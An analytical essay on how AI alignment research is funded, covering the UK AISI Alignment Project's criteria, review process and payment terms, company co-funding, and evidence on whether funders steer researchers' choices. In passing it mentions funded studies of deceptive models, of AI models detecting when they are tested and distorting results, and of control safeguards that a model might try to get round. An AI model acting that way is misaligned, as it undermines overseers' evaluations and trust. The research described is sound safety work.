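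AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, but Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist at the time, seemed to favour theory. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, posted on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, Irving (2025) wrote that a core theme of the fund was to bring more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory into safety research. However, AISI also asked for tangible outputs and paid against monthly reports, which suits experimenters better than people trying to prove theorems.

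### Five criteria, all of them compulsory

An application had to meet all five criteria in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The table's last column applies them to the invented pair's deception probes.

| Criterion | What AISI asked for | The deception probes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A clearly defined problem, and an account of how the work would advance alignment research | Strong, because undetected deception is a central worry |
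| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, a realistic budget and timetable, and a plan for what might go wrong | Depends on finding examples of unprompted deception |
| Innovation | Something new, beyond a small improvement on existing work | Weak unless the comparison with a text-only monitor is new |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs, and a plan for getting the findings to people who could use them | Strong if a developer is willing to try the probes |
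| Team | Expertise, a track record, clear roles and a justified budget | Depends on the pair's earlier work |

Under this rule, an outstanding idea cannot make up for a weakness elsewhere. ARIA, by contrast, did not require its theorists to do well on every criterion. The rule is good at keeping out flawed proposals but rejects many sound ones, even if reviewers are usually right. Suppose reviewers judge each of the five criteria correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A proposal that deserves to pass on all five then passes only 59% of the time (0.9^5), and one that deserves to fail on just one criterion passes less than 7% of the time.

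AISI may have applied its five tests less strictly than this suggests. When an applicant asked which criteria were most decisive, AISI answered that it evaluated EOIs "holistically" and that clear relevance, feasibility and practical impact helped most. That answer is hard to reconcile with five separate tests unless the pass mark for each was low.

Actionability is the hardest criterion for a theorist to meet, and AISI described it in two ways. The guidance required outputs to be clear, tangible and in line with the research priorities, which a published proof could satisfy. On its website, AISI asked for outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations, or the development or deployment of safe AI, so a mathematician who read only the website might reasonably have decided not to apply.

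The team criterion limited which newcomers could benefit. AISI welcomed people just beginning to explore alignment, but said that applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to succeed. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills already. Doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. These rules suit established professors who turn to alignment from another subject much better than they suit recent graduates, who are the typical borderline applicants at the Long-Term Future Fund.

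### Sponsors who shortlist, help and then withdraw

An EOI could contain up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, along with links to five earlier pieces of work. AISI's research sponsors reviewed the EOIs that passed basic checks. They then worked with the shortlisted applicants for three or four weeks on the scope, methods, risks and costs of their projects.

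AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", according to the second version of *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025). Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed. The panel gave recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions.

Independent review is a safeguard only at the last stage. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The sponsors rejected about 700 of them at the first stage, and the independent panel later rejected 41.

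AISI planned to announce the shortlist one week after the deadline. Reading 800 EOIs once, at 15 minutes each, would take 200 hours. The sponsors could start on early applications before the deadline, but they probably had little time for second opinions unless many people were reading.

Sponsors may also have found it easier to see the value of work like their own. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that many of the institute's alignment questions concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot check directly. The institute's researchers wrote more about these topics because they had worked on them, and they warned readers not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance. The sponsors' expertise would have helped them find the best proposals on debate, but an equally good proposal from an unfamiliar field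 may have looked vague to them.

AISI could measure this at little cost by giving outside reviewers a random sample of the rejected EOIs. If the reviewers would have shortlisted 5 out of 50, that would suggest there are about 70 such EOIs among the 700. The reviewers might be wrong about some of them, but AISI would at least learn which fields those EOIs came from.

The sponsors' help was probably most valuable to newcomers. An economist may have a good theorem about incentives without knowing how an AI developer could use it, and a sponsor can help her work out the theory of impact. But the panel then had to choose among 101 proposals that had all received expert help, and reviewers find it harder to agree when proposals are similar in quality. Sponsors had also seen how applicants responded when someone found a flaw in their plan, which the panel could not see. A sponsor could report this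 to the panel in a short factual note without having a vote.

After the award, the sponsor is involved again, typically through a monthly monitoring call. When AISI's staff review the final report, they are partly assessing their own work, because they shortlisted the project and helped design it. The bias that AISI kept out of the panel could therefore reappear in its account of the results. Having an outsider read the final reports would reduce this risk.

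### How long a theorist has

In the first version of *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (30 July 2025), AISI recommended that all projects last four to six months and said it would consider longer ones case by case. Two weeks later, it still recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, but 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general.

The difference in time matters a great deal for theory. If a mathematician has a 5% chance each month of finding a proof, she has a 26% chance of finding it within six months and a 71% chance within two years. An experimenter who runs out of time can usually report the experiments already done, but an unfinished proof may be worth very little.

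AISI did not enforce the shorter limit strictly, even for its own money. Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, won two years of funding from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department. The grant supports five full-time researchers, according to the ELLIS Institute. The project studies whether AI models can detect when they are being tested, and how to stop this from distorting the results. Because the project is empirical, it shows that AISI could be flexible, but not that theorists got the same treatment.

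### Monthly payment for a proof

AISI pays in arrears, so the recipient's employer has to cover the costs first. If a £300,000 project lasts a year and AISI pays two months after the money is spent, the employer needs about £50,000 of its own to keep the project going. A university can easily find that much, but a small non-profit may not be able to. AISI would consider making one payment in advance, depending on need.

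The larger problem for a theorist is deciding what to promise, because she can't predict when she will prove a theorem. She could agree to less ambitious milestones, such as proving a special case, writing up the approaches that failed, or presenting the problem to specialists in another field. AISI accepts research papers as deliverables, so she does not have to produce software. She may still favour questions she already knows how to answer, because answering them gives her something to report at each milestone.

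The risk is greatest if the main question turns out to be too hard. When a recipient cannot complete a project, AISI holds a formal review, after which it may end the funding or ask for part of it back unless there are valid reasons. A serious but failed attempt at a proof ought to be a valid reason. AISI could encourage bolder proposals by saying so in advance.

Some of AISI's problems suit these terms fairly well. In debate, AI systems argue about an answer so that a less capable judge can tell whether it is right. In one version, a prover divides its answer into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. AISI's researchers have proved that a suitable estimator exists, but the proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm, which quickly becomes too slow to use as problems grow. AISI suspects that the exponential running time is unavoidable, and asks theorists to prove this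 or find a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions that would allow a fast algorithm.

A proof or a counterexample would be a clear output, and the search for better assumptions can produce partial results. A theorist who wants to find out whether debate is the right problem to study will find it much harder to write milestones. AISI's terms therefore seem to favour theorists who work on well-defined problems over those who look for new ones.

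### Theorists among the winners

AISI describes three of the 60 projects in its announcement, and two of them are largely theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of these two. They use mechanism design to examine how developers could control AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result. One of their questions, which has no close equivalent among people, is whether a developer's ability to decide exactly what an AI system remembers or forgets provides new ways to influence its behaviour.

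Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Researchers can't easily predict which solution an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards aligned solutions. The project is close to the work on inductive biases in Open Philanthropy's call.

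Two Canadian projects are also partly theoretical. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto plans to use game theory to give provable guarantees against misaligned behaviour when several AI agents work together, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funded her. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang of the Alberta institute Amii also won support. Kong's project is about the statistical foundations of training a model further after its initial training.

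So the rules did not exclude theory. All four projects fit an established discipline such as economics, physics or statistics, and several of the researchers hold senior posts or named chairs. Such researchers can easily meet the team criterion, and their universities can wait for payment. The list of winners alone does not show whether theorists had a worse chance than experimenters, because that depends on how many of each applied.

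The third project AISI describes comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides the fund's direction. AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the review of EOIs onwards, and nothing suggests he had any say in his own organisation's grant. Publishing how AISI handled the application would still be worthwhile, because the field is small enough for such cases to recur.

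### Company money in a public fund

The funders include several AI companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million. If all of this went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each. Some of the support may have been computing credits, since Amazon had offered up to £5 million of them.

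AISI let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. But OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) does not influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that AISI can fund. The timing supports this, because full applications had been due four months earlier and OpenAI says experts had already reviewed the pool.

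A funder's own criteria change which projects get funded only when it picks one that AISI would not have funded with the same money. Suppose the panel ranks all the projects and the original £15 million covers the top 33. If a company adds money for one more and chooses the project ranked 5th, AISI can move its own money to the project ranked 34th. The result is the same as if the company had let AISI choose. If the company picks the project ranked 50th, that project gets funded instead of the 34th. Outsiders could check whether this had happened if AISI published which partner paid for which project and whether the panel had ranked that project above the funding cutoff.

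At least one partner restricted its choice. Amii (2026) reports that CIFAR's programme funded four Canadian researchers as part of the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project was therefore partly a set of separate budgets, and an applicant's chances could depend on where she worked. This seems harmless, since a Canadian programme might not have paid for research in Britain anyway. The 60 projects came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

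It is unclear whether Anthropic or any other AI company scored applications. A company could influence decisions without scoring applications. AISI tests the companies' models and advertises its priority access to those models when recruiting staff, so it has a reason to avoid annoying the companies. The best test of the fund's independence would be how it handles a proposal to show that a particular company's safety method fails.

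OpenAI argues that outside researchers should pursue conceptual and theoretical work, especially ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. It thinks companies are better placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. There is a good case for this division of labour, and it fits AISI's interest in theory. It also suits OpenAI, because research that doesn't use its models is unlikely to expose problems in them. The ELLIS researchers' work on models that notice when they are being tested helps offset this, since companies rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

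Publication terms matter as much as the choice of projects. AISI said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder. Researchers keep the rights to what they produce but give the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others. This licence is useful if it helps developers adopt a safety method, but a researcher whose results might embarrass a funder needs a written promise that no funder can delay or block publication.

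The trade publication DIGIT doubted how seriously the companies and the government took the fund, and called £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. The comparison is a fair criticism of their priorities, but it doesn't show how much the money matters to a small field. OpenAI's $7.5 million alone is more than half of Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects, by Transformer's count.

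### A different design for the systemic safety grants

AISI had relied much more on outside reviewers in an earlier programme, its systemic safety grants, which support research on protecting institutions and infrastructure that increasingly rely on AI, such as hospitals, courts and telephone networks. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the evaluation. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* gives the numbers.

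| | Alignment Project | Systemic safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Who reviewed them first | AISI's research sponsors | More than 150 external reviewers |
| Shortlisted | 101 (about 13%) | 82 (about 27%) |
| Who assessed the shortlist | Expert reviewers and a board | An expert panel with an outside chair |
| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
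| Usual maximum grant | £1 million | £200,000 |

Applicants had about a 7% chance overall in each programme, but AISI made most of its rejections at a different stage in each. If 150 reviewers read six applications each, all 300 applications could have three readers. If the Alignment Project had 20 sponsors, each would have had to read 40 EOIs to give every applicant even one reader. Evidence on peer review shows that several independent readings make a shortlist less dependent on one person's taste.

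The Alignment Project's short list also kept the number of applicants small enough for AISI to offer each one a sponsor's help. A sponsor who spends ten hours on each shortlisted proposal can help only four applicants in a working week. Applicants knew that a month of extra work was worthwhile if they were likely to be funded. With a 24% success rate, about three in four would have done that work without getting a grant.

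AISI would have struggled to find 150 outside reviewers for alignment. Many academics can judge a study of AI in hospitals because they know hospitals or the methods involved, but far fewer can judge whether a result in complexity theory would make AI safer. AISI could still have combined the two designs, with academics checking the quality of the mathematics and sponsors judging its relevance. Open Philanthropy divided the work similarly when it reviewed MIRI's papers.

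Conceptual work did pass outside review in the earlier programme. One of the 20 grants went to Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang of Oxford for *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*. Most of the others concern practical topics such as wearable devices, workplace training or the security of telecoms networks. AISI made the final selection, so it could still shape the portfolio after the outside review.

### The second round

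The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026 and said a second round would open that summer. A month later, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect it. By August, AISI thought a second round was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI has not explained the change on the project's website, and it is unclear whether Irving's move to Resolution had anything to do with it.

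The change is hard on applicants who narrowly missed out. AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, but told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in a future round. The change also puts newcomers who won grants in an awkward position. An economist with a permanent post can return to her old subject when the grant ends, but a theorist hired by her university for a six-month project in early 2026 has probably already had to look for another job.

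## Do funding criteria decide which problems researchers pick?

Open Philanthropy, ARIA and AISI have each published lists of problems they want researchers to solve. Critics say that funders' preferences decide what the whole field works on, but they mean several things by this. Researchers may change topic to get money. Funders may favour projects whose progress is easy to see. The field may adopt the largest funder's preferences, and that funder's fear of controversy may leave whole subjects unfunded. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

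### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether scientists change topics for money comes from biology. NIH sometimes reserves money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and issues a call for proposals on it. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented?*, examined calls that offered roughly $2–3 million each. He measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing its wording with the scientist's published abstracts, as American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains. Scientists who apply to more distant calls would have to change their research more, so the pattern of applications shows how reluctant scientists are to make such changes.

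Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before changing her research by 30%, far more than NIH awards under any of its common grants. In an early version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year.

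Researchers' decisions to apply for funding depended much more on how similar the topic was to their earlier work than on money, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for proposals therefore mostly attracts people who already work on similar topics.

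Winning a grant changed what scientists studied. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) compares applicants to NIH calls for proposals on particular subjects. Their proposals were equally good, but their chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The calls also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

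AISI's grants fit this pattern. Bergemann and Morris took up alignment by applying mechanism design, which they already knew well, so the grant changed their question more than their methods. AISI's grants average at most £450,000 per project, which could pay for that kind of move but, on Myers's figures, would rarely persuade a senior academic to start again in an unfamiliar field.

However, Myers studied biologists with laboratories, staff and years of specialised training. A graduate student has much less to give up, and $50,000 may decide her first topic. Many alignment researchers are probably in this position. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's history of the field based on 323 events, counts 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, so many of their authors must be new. Myers's results suggest that funders have little lasting influence over established scientists, but do not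 rule out a large influence over newcomers.

Some critics outside the field say that philanthropists who fear future catastrophes draw AI researchers away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Grants of ordinary size are unlikely to divert many established academics for long. They could divert students, but critics would need to show what those students would otherwise have studied.

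### Grants that tolerate failure

The terms of a grant can also influence research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded under two systems. NIH usually funds a defined project for three to five years, and its reviewers are unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people instead of projects, typically appointing them for five years and renewing them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of money while they look for other funding.

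Azoulay and his co-authors followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. For comparison, they used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. HHMI does not choose at random, so they gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled its choices. If HHMI had an estimated probability p of choosing someone with a prizewinner's record, that prizewinner received the weight

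w = p / (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person, and one with a 60% chance counts as one and a half.

After adjustment, HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Because they published more papers overall, flops were about as common per paper as in the comparison group. Azoulay and his co-authors take the flops as a sign of riskier research, but the papers' keywords are better evidence of exploration. The keywords show that HHMI's scientists worked on newer topics, and that their topics changed more after their appointment.

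The study can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of money and prestige. HHMI's research budgets were generous, and the weights adjust only for measurable qualities. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is probably too large to be true, and HHMI's approach probably wouldn't work beyond a narrow elite.

Even a much smaller effect would matter for alignment theory, where early failure is common. AISI's terms were closer to NIH's, because it asked for monthly reports and at first preferred projects of four to six months. The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants to theorists were closer to HHMI's in that the fund chose people and demanded no particular result. But those grants were small, and the theorists soon had to look for more money.

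### Work that shows progress

John Wentworth, one of those theorists, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field has drifted towards easy problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in the Alignment Research Center's contest. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate between AI systems and soon has some modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, although it is hard to measure whether they make AI safer.

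Funding criteria can change which problems a field works on even if no researcher switches topic for money and no funder prefers one topic to another. Suppose 50 people work on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 20% of the first group and 70% of the second have results to show, and funders renew only those people's grants. After two years, 2 people still work on the hard problem and about 25 on the easier one. A funder could keep the balance between the two groups by comparing researchers only with others who work on the same problem.

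Whether the funder should do so depends on the value of the hard problem and whether anyone can make progress on it. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His critics reply that many researchers once dismissed neural networks for missing the essence of language, but that steady work on what seemed superficial succeeded.

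Wentworth also blames recruitment more than funding. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, and that student clubs have mostly brought in people without it. If he is right, giving Alice a longer grant would not help much, and funders should look for different people. AISI did some of this by funding the physicist Eva Silverstein.

It is plausible that funding criteria influence which problems researchers pick, and the HHMI study suggests that patient funding encourages exploration. But nobody has shown how much of the field's shift towards experiments came from funders rewarding visible progress. Some of it may have come from the arrival of large language models, which made many of today's experiments possible.

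### What the money bought

If funders' choices closely controlled researchers' choices, a sharp change in spending should soon appear in what researchers publish. One such change happened in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written that October, sorts Open Philanthropy's technical grants by topic, mostly based on their titles. Of the $28 million granted so far that year, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do or tend to do. Most of these grants were connected to a single call for proposals.

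Grants for all other technical topics fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Transformer separately counted a similar amount for alignment and oversight in 2024. Yet *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted 125 papers on interpretability in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. Open Philanthropy's spending recovered in 2025, too late to explain the growth in 2024. The paper counts come from a keyword search, which may miss some papers and include others that have little to do with safety, but they don't suggest that researchers left interpretability when the largest funder's money went elsewhere.

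*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also adds up $763.6 million of individual grants from all funders up to June 2026.

| Topic | Grants recorded |
|---|---|
| Building the field, for example through fellowships and new funds | $326.1 million, more than any other topic |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 |
| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023 |
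| Interpretability | $1.04 million |

These totals need care, because two Open Philanthropy grants alone exceed the figure for interpretability. One, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, gave $737,000 for work led by Atticus Geiger, and the other gave $562,128 for David Bau's research at Northeastern University. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that attention to interpretability is about 37 times what its funding would predict, but given these grants, that ratio must be too high.

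In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, about two-thirds of the money for evaluations comes from government bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU. Much of it seems to be those bodies' own budgets, which outside researchers could not apply for. The paper also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But it records about $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 alone.

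Grant titles also don't always show what researchers do. In 1980, NIH's reviewers liked two of the three projects in an application by the biologist Mario Capecchi and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded him anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. An analyst who classified his grant by the projects the reviewers liked would have put it under the wrong topic.

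### Who had the idea first?

The history of single topics shows more about cause and effect than the totals do. Redwood Research works on AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, and Redwood did not have a formal research plan for control until the end of that period. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed tests of control among its favourite areas. It seems to have funded a group that developed a topic, then recommended that topic to everyone else.

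Philanthropists had even less to do with the growth of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, but records no grants for the topic. Companies had adopted the method as a standard way to make their models useful.

The decline of agent foundations is harder to interpret, but the taste of the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, did not decide it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more in 2020 than in 2016 despite its doubts, and MIRI later gave up on technical research for its own reasons. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests instead that donors stopped finding such abstract theory convincing.

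A more enthusiastic funder might still have created a larger field. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a retrospective by Richard Ngo, one reader argues that only MIRI and a few academics have come close to seriously attempting a theory of intelligence as simple as the theories in physics. If so, the lack of results is weak evidence that the approach is wrong. But another commenter, who worked on agent foundations early on, doubts that the work has much connection to today's AI systems. He calls it an extremely fun field and leaves others to decide whether it deserves funding.

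### Subjects that Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, these subjects made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and it no longer planned to enter new causes by default. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for not anticipating the change better.

In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka says he believes that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, it had to be obvious that a good project carried little reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

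The hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. Moskovitz had already objected that this kind of explanation is too narrow. In comments quoted by a listener, he says that he also spends "energy, attention, stress, political influence" on grants, that these are scarcer than money, and that he can't separate himself from responsibility for grantees. His account is more sympathetic than Habryka's, but under either account, an applicant in one of these subjects would be refused even if the research were good.

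A small part of a large funder's budget can be most of a small field's funding. Suppose a field receives $5 million a year, including $4 million from a donor who gives $400 million in total. If the donor stops funding the field, the donor's giving falls by 1% and the field loses 80% of its money. Other donors can replace some of this. When Good Ventures dropped some organisations, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other donors, and some of their money went to those organisations.

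Good Ventures announced its withdrawal itself, so the claim that one donor's limits can exclude whole subjects is well supported. However, the AI-related subjects that listeners mentioned were AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed) and right-wing policy work, neither of which is a technical approach to alignment. There is little evidence that Moskovitz's concerns affected the choice between technical approaches such as interpretability and theory.

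Moskovitz also said that he would rather not explain particular decisions, because people use the information to attack him. This is understandable, but researchers who don't know the limits may avoid more subjects than he meant to exclude. Counts of rejected proposals would miss this effect, because they don't include proposals that were never written.

### The funders' side

This makes it harder to assess funders' common reply that they receive too few good applications. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy was turning away many good researchers. It is weaker evidence on whether the funder shaped the field, because people who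 expect a refusal don't usually prepare an excellent project.

Funders can also argue that a list of priorities helps newcomers. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had barely thought about the topics and advised them to read its reasons before choosing an area. Someone new to alignment might otherwise spend months finding out which questions are still open. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas but gave priority to proposals within them.

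This is a good defence of the list, but it includes an admission that the list steers newcomers. They benefit if the funder chooses a better problem than they would have chosen themselves. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and said it expected its priorities to change. Such a change matters most for a doctoral student, who may spend five years on a topic that the funder stops recommending after one year.

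Researchers and funders may also have reached the same view independently. Both saw language models improve rapidly after 2020, which gave them reason to conclude that experiments on these models had become more useful. Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisors when it drew up its list, so researchers also influenced the funder.

Many alignment researchers work for AI companies and don't need grants. A foundation's criteria affect them only indirectly, for example if it paid for their training. But they may face pressure from their employer instead. Wentworth uses a story about an imaginary company to suggest that the head of an AI company will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety allows the company to keep racing ahead. This claim is worth checking, because companies may now influence the choice of topics more than any foundation does.

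### Separating influence from agreement

If 60 of 100 applicants choose one of a funder's favourite topics, the funder can't tell from that number how many it persuaded. It persuaded 5 if 55 would have chosen those topics anyway, but 30 if only 30 would have.

The funder could ask applicants what they would study if the same money came with no conditions. They would answer honestly only if they trusted the funder not to show reviewers their answers. Comparing proposals with applicants' earlier papers would be more reliable, though it would not work for applicants who have not published.

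Following applicants after the decision would also help. A researcher who chose a topic for the money will probably return to her old work if the funder rejects her application, while one who already believed in the topic will look for another way to continue. Some researchers who believed in it will still give up because they can't afford to continue. An evaluator should therefore record whether rejected applicants chose a different problem or left research.

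AISI could repeat Myers's study on a small scale. OpenAI says its contribution paid for additional projects that AISI had already vetted. If so, some projects received money only because the budget grew, and they were probably about as good as the best of the 41 that AISI rejected after shortlisting. In 2028, when most of the grants will have ended, AISI could compare what the two groups of researchers are working on. The groups would be small, so only a large difference would be convincing.

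A sudden loss of funding can also show whether funders influence which problems researchers pick, if nothing else changes at the same time. FTX's collapse in November 2022 cut off its grants for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, which changed what many researchers wanted to study. The end of AISI's plan for a second round may provide a clearer test, especially in areas of theory that few other funders support.

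A funder could also run an experiment with its list of research areas. It could pick several areas that it values about equally, mark a random half of them as favourites for each visitor to its website, and then judge all proposals by the same standard. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 200 saw a given area marked and 200 saw it unmarked. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second chose that area, the funder would have slightly better than an even chance of detecting the difference. Applicants would tell each other what they saw, which would make the effect harder to measure. The funder would also have to tell them afterwards that some of its favourites were chosen at random.
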